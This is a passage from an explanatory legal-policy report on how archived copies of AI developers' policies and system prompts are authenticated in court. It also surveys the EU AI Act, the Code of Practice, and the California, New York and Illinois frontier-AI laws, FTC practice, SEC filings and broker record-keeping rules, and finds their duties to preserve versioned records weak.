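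Prosecutors used screenshots of pages from the Internet Archive in *United States v. Gasperini*, a computer intrusion case. The Archive's office manager testified about how it captures and stores pages, and compared the screenshots with the Archive's own records. In 2018 the Second Circuit held that the trial judge had properly admitted the screenshots.

In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), however, the Fifth Circuit ruled that the trial judge was wrong to take judicial notice of a Wayback Machine page, which means accepting it without proof because its accuracy is beyond reasonable question. A bankruptcy trustee suing over an unpaid bid at an online auction had relied on the page as a copy of the auctioneer's terms. The court held that a private archive isn't reliable enough for judicial notice, and the trustee had no witness who could vouch for how the archive worked. The parties disputed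 what a company's website had promised on a particular date, as they might in a case about an AI developer's usage policy.

Claimants rarely need to bring Internet Archive staff to court. The Archive sells a standard affidavit confirming that printouts match its records and explaining the date in each link. In the affidavit, the Archive also warns that an image may come from a different date than the page around it. Since 2017, Rule 902 has let a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic system produces accurate results, or that a copy matches the original data. The other side must get notice and a chance to inspect the material.

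Hashes are a normal way to compare a copy with the original data. If a researcher saved a policy as a signed WACZ file in March, an expert can certify that the file in court has the same hash as the original. The researcher may still have to testify about the capture, since a matching hash doesn't prove that the developer's server sent that text.

Courts may exclude even an authenticated record if it is hearsay, a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. They usually don't exclude a developer's own policy as hearsay when an opponent uses it against the company, but they may exclude a news report that describes the policy.

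The cheapest way to authenticate a copy is often to ask the developer to admit that it is genuine, which both federal and California procedure allow. A company would find it hard to deny that a file is genuine when the file is still on its own website, as OpenAI's old guidelines were when the Raines cited them.

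## What the law requires developers to keep and publish

A statute can require developers to keep records from the day a system launches. A litigation hold starts only when somebody expects a claim, and by then the developer may have overwritten the relevant prompt. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some AI developers to document their systems. These laws do more to get safety documents published than to preserve old versions of them, and none requires storage that would reveal a later edit.

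### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest record-keeping duties on providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. High-risk uses include hiring, education, border control and many medical devices. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. The documentation includes the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones, changes over the system's life, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff.

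Under Article 18, the provider must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market and show it to the authorities on request. The public has no right to see it. Each member state must also decide how its authorities can get the file if the provider goes bankrupt. The Character.AI case shows that this is a real problem. It is less clear whether a provider has to keep every superseded version. A company with one current file and a list of changes could argue that it had complied, but an investigator couldn't learn the earlier wording from an entry such as "dosage wording revised".

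Articles 12 and 19 require that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life, and that its provider keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Businesses that use the system have a similar duty. If a patient is harmed on April 3 and the family's lawyer first writes in November, the provider and the hospital could both have lawfully deleted the logs in October. The Act doesn't require either of them to hash or sign the logs.

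The European Commission's *Article 73* restricts how a provider may alter an AI system after a serious incident. The provider must report the incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident is widespread or disrupts critical infrastructure. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. If the investigation involves altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, Article 73(6) requires the provider to inform the authorities first.

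This restriction requires the provider to inform the authorities, not get their permission, so it could email them one day and retrain the model the next. Because the restriction applies to investigations that follow a report, read literally it doesn't stop an engineer from replacing the system prompt in a routine update during the 15 days before the report is due. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes the ban more broadly, as covering any relevant alteration during the investigation that the provider hasn't told the authorities about. That reading would be more useful to investigators, but it comes from a summary of draft guidance.

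Article 73 does not require providers to save a complete copy of a system before changing it. Such a duty would preserve the evidence and still let the provider stop the system from hurting anyone else. A stricter rule that banned all changes would be worse, because the provider may have to change the system to prevent that harm.

Most of these obligations don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before they were due to start on August 2, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The regulation also simplified documentation for smaller companies, according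 to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, judging by the amended wording in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which does not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU delayed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Until December 2027, it is hard to see which incidents a provider would have to report under it.

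If the health assistant counts as a medical device, Article 73 requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights law. An overdose would instead fall under the EU's medical device rules, which contain an almost identical restriction on altering a device before telling the authorities.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude, and these have applied since August 2, 2025. For models already on sale by then, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Under Article 53, the developer must keep up-to-date documentation of how it trained and tested the model and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there to keep a copy for ten years. The developer is then not the only holder of the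 documentation, although it chooses the representative, which may be its own subsidiary.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The Code's transparency chapter comes closest of these rules to requiring a version history. Signatories complete a standard Model Documentation Form, update it when the model changes, and keep the earlier versions until ten years after the model's release. The form has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash if the developer distributes the weights. For a hosted model, the developer can give just a web address, which identifies the service but not the weights behind it.

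Measure 1.3 of that chapter, on quality and integrity, commits signatories to retain the documented information as evidence of compliance and to protect it from "unintended alterations". That wording covers accidental overwrites but arguably not deliberate edits by someone with authority to make them, which matter most to an investigator. The measure encourages signatories to follow established technical standards but doesn't require hashes, outside timestamps or an append-only log.

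The safety chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories must give each revision of their safety framework a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the text changed, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. They also send the AI Office a report on each model, including its system prompt. This gives a public authority dated copies, outside the developer's control, of the claim record and part of the configuration record.

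That copy is of limited use to investigators. The full reports are confidential, and signatories publish summaries only when needed to manage serious risks. A signatory must update a report when its safety case changes materially, which won't happen every time an engineer edits a prompt. The AI Office might therefore still hold a version containing the pharmacist rule after the developer has removed it.

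### California, New York and Illinois

The three American laws use nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and a *large frontier developer* is a company that trains one and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws focus on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. One patient's overdose is far below that threshold, so these laws would help the patient's family only indirectly, by making the developer's general safety documents public.

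The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) took effect first, on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. A developer that makes a material modification to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "material modification".

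In May 2025, Anthropic loosened its security standard eight days before launching Claude Opus 4. If SB 53 had been in force and covered that policy, the 30-day deadline would have allowed Anthropic to publish the change as late as June 13, three weeks after the launch that relied on it. Anthropic called the change minor, so given the missing definition, it might also have argued that it didn't have to publish anything.

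SB 53 also has no provision requiring a developer to keep a framework that it has replaced. It does require a developer that redacts part of a published document to keep the hidden text for five years. As a result, a developer that publishes a paragraph in full can overwrite it a month later without keeping a copy, even though it would have had to keep the same paragraph for five years if it had redacted it.

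A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model. The report, which can be part of a system card, covers the release date, intended uses and general restrictions. Large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments. The developer decides how much modification counts as substantial and explains its approach in its framework. The 30-day rule doesn't apply to these reports, so a company could revise a system card without explaining the change.

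The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that passed off an edited framework as the original would probably break this rule. But the rule provides no way to detect the edit, and the state's attorney general would have to find the original elsewhere.

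New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the earlier text with one much closer to California's law, including the 30-day rule and the five-year retention requirement for redacted material.

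An earlier New York State Senate version of the bill would have been much better for investigators. It would have required developers to keep an unredacted safety protocol, "including records and dates of any updates or revisions", for as long as the model was deployed plus five years, and to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The amended law includes neither duty. Lawmakers had already removed a requirement for outside audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million.

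New York may use regulation to recover some of what it lost. The state office that will administer the law can add publication and reporting requirements, and the statute lists sending safety frameworks to the office as one possibility. The office could, without new legislation, require developers to send every version on the day it takes effect, which would give the state a dated series that no developer could revise.

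Illinois went furthest. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency rules, describes any material deviations, assesses internal controls and signs the report. The developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days of receiving the report and keep the full report until five years after it withdraws the model.

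From 2027, developers have to publish transparency reports and file a disclosure statement that identifies the company and its owners. In the enacted text, the duty to write and publish a framework begins on January 1, 2028, and the audits also start that year. Summaries of the law tend to list only the audits as delayed.

An annual audit could catch a developer that had quietly changed its framework, but the auditor can't serve as an archive. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents but may forbid it to copy them, take notes or remove anything from the building. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) adds that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report. The auditor could solve much of this problem by listing in the published report a hash of each document it reads. Years later, a court could use the hash to check whether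 a file the developer produces is the one the auditor read.

SB 315 also requires developers to provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easier for a tracker to compare versions, but the law does not require developers to keep earlier files online.

None of the three state laws has an equivalent of Article 73(6). After a critical safety incident, a developer has 15 days to report to California and 72 hours to report to New York or Illinois. The report has to include little more than the date, why the event qualifies and a short description. The developer doesn't have to identify the model version, attach the system prompt or preserve either. Only the state attorneys general can seek penalties, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their laws.

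| Rules | Who and when | What they must keep | What they must publish about changes | Protection against later edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Technical documentation for 10 years, logs for at least 6 months | Nothing from the technical file | Signed and dated test reports; limits on altering a system after an incident |
| AI Act and Code, general-purpose models | Developers since August 2025; the Code binds only signatories | Under the Code, earlier documentation for 10 years | Summaries of some safety documents | Under the Code, protection from "unintended alterations" and copies at the AI Office |
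| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers, since January 2026 | Redacted passages for 5 years | New framework and reasons within 30 days | Ban on false statements |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Redacted passages for 5 years | New framework and reasons within 30 days | Ban on false statements |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, from 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Redacted passages for 5 years, audit reports for deployment plus 5 years | New framework and reasons within 30 days | Ban on false statements; annual audit |

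Government contracts could go further than these statutes. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing, proposed a standard clause for AI suppliers, GSAR 552.239-7001. A proposed clause doesn't bind a supplier until it is in a contract, so anyone investigating a harm at a federal agency should start with the contract in force when the harm occurred. A buyer as large as the GSA could insist on a dated notice of every change to a system prompt or filter, even if no law required it.

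### Anthropic's two frameworks

SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, so it matters which document counts as the framework. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the new requirements and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

When Anthropic released its new compliance framework in December 2025, it said the framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements. The older policy would continue to describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond or differed from the law.

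There is a reasonable argument for this. If every promise in the voluntary policy could lead to a fine, Anthropic's lawyers would have a strong reason to delete the ambitious ones. The company can also revise a voluntary policy quickly when it learns that a safeguard doesn't work, without first checking whether the revision breaks the law.

Gallagher sees the arrangement as a way to minimise legal commitments. In Gallagher's account, the compliance framework is much thinner than the voluntary policy and sorts risks into tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. The detailed commitments are therefore in the voluntary policy, which can't be enforced. Gallagher adds that outside audits wouldn't solve the problem, because an auditor checking whether Anthropic had followed the compliance framework would probably find that it had.

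The wording of SB 53 partly supports the critics. A developer has to describe how it "approaches" risk thresholds and safeguards, and a fairly vague document can meet that requirement. New York's version is stricter and requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. From January 2027, regulators there could reasonably ask whether a vague framework is detailed enough.

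But the law still partly covers the voluntary policy. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, which fairly describes the Responsible Scaling Policy. An attorney general could argue that the policy counts as a framework too, though Anthropic would answer that it has designated a different document. A case based on the ban on false statements is more promising, because the ban covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, wherever it says it. Anthropic could face a penalty if it wrote in its voluntary policy that a safeguard was in place when it knew it wasn't, but dropping a promise about the future would not be a false statement.

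If only the compliance framework counts, Anthropic also has no duty under SB 53 to publish or justify changes to its voluntary policy, though it did both for the February 2026 rewrite, which removed the policy's hardest commitments. An investigator will need the versions of both documents from the day of the harm, and will be relying on Anthropic's willingness to keep its archive of the voluntary policy.

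Gallagher would prefer that someone other than the developers write the standards, as an independent board does for American company accounts. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher quotes, has defended SB 53's loose requirements, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to set the right standards. Record-keeping is easier to legislate, because a law can require a developer to keep the text of the safeguards it promised in 2026 without anyone knowing which safeguards will suit the models of 2028.

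### Consumer protection law

Consumer protection law applies to usage policies and terms of service, which the frontier laws barely address. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. In February 2024 it published *AI (and other) Companies*, a warning to firms tempted to loosen their privacy terms to train models on customers' data. The FTC said a company might break the law if it adopted more permissive data practices and told people only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to its terms.

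The agency had enforced this principle before. In 2004 it settled with Gateway Learning, an educational publisher that had promised not to share customers' details, rented them out, and then rewrote its privacy policy to allow it. In 2023 it brought a similar case against the genetic-testing company 1Health, which had widened the list of companies that could receive customers' data but had not properly told customers who had already handed theirs over.

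Both cases involved data that customers had supplied under the old terms. The same reasoning would be harder to use against a developer that removed the pharmacist rule from its usage policy, because a company can normally change how its product will work in future. The FTC would have a better case if the developer still advertised that the assistant refers dosage questions to a pharmacist. The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case against an AI developer for quietly weakening a safety promise, though its 2026 demands for documents from Anthropic and OpenAI cover related subjects.

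The FTC's warning also doesn't require anyone to keep old terms, so the agency needs the same archived copies as everyone else. Pages on the FTC's own website can disappear too. In October 2025 Wired reported that the agency had taken down several posts about AI from its previous leadership.

### Securities filings

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to make statements that it can't later retract unnoticed. It files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes it in a database called EDGAR. Each filing gets its own number and date. To correct a filing, the company submits an amendment as a new document, and the original stays in EDGAR. If the company abandons the sale, its public filings stay there too, along with its request to withdraw.

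Anthropic's 2026 S-1 is therefore a different kind of record from its website, because the SEC holds the copies and sets the dates. Anthropic could not replace a sentence in a filed copy or backdate it. If the company describes a safety policy in the filing and later changes the description in an amendment, anyone can download both and compare them. A court would also have little trouble accepting that the text was genuine.

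Companies check a share registration filing more carefully than a blog post. Once the registration takes effect, investors who bought the shares can sue over a materially false statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A patient harmed by a chatbot can't sue under that law, but could quote the filing as the developer's own account of its safeguards on a known date.

The filing covers only what matters to investors. It might mention that the company publishes system cards and has a safety policy, but it is unlikely to contain a system prompt or the threshold of a dosage filter. Companies also commonly state that their website contents are not part of the filing, so a link to a usage policy doesn't preserve the policy, and an investigator would still have to find the linked page in an archive. A company could avoid this by filing the policy itself as an exhibit.

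### How brokers keep their records

The AI laws have no equivalent of SEC Rule 17a-4, which requires American securities brokers to keep business communications for at least three years and many financial records for six. When the SEC allowed electronic storage in 1997, it required a format that prevented anyone from rewriting or erasing the records.

Since 2023 brokers have been allowed to use ordinary storage instead, if the system keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, including who made it where that applies, and can recreate the original record. If the developer of the health assistant worked under this rule and an employee deleted the line about pharmacists, the system would have to show the deletion, the time and the employee's name, and be able to restore the line. The developer would also have to name a senior executive or an outside firm with independent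 access to the records, who would promise to give them to the regulator on request.

Regulators enforce the storage requirement even if nobody has altered a record. In 2016 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises brokers, fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for keeping records in a form that could be changed. By contrast, none of the three state laws prohibits a developer from storing its old safety frameworks in an editable folder or deleting them.

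The rule would be easy to adapt to prompts, policies, filter settings, approvals and the hashes of weights. Conversations would need an exception for users' deletion requests.

Brokers' experience also shows that such a rule is weakest when records never enter the storage system. In December 2021 the SEC fined JPMorgan's brokerage business $125 million because employees, including senior managers, had discussed business on WhatsApp and in personal emails that the firm didn't keep. An engineer who changed a prompt through a tool outside the recorded process would leave the same kind of gap in the record.
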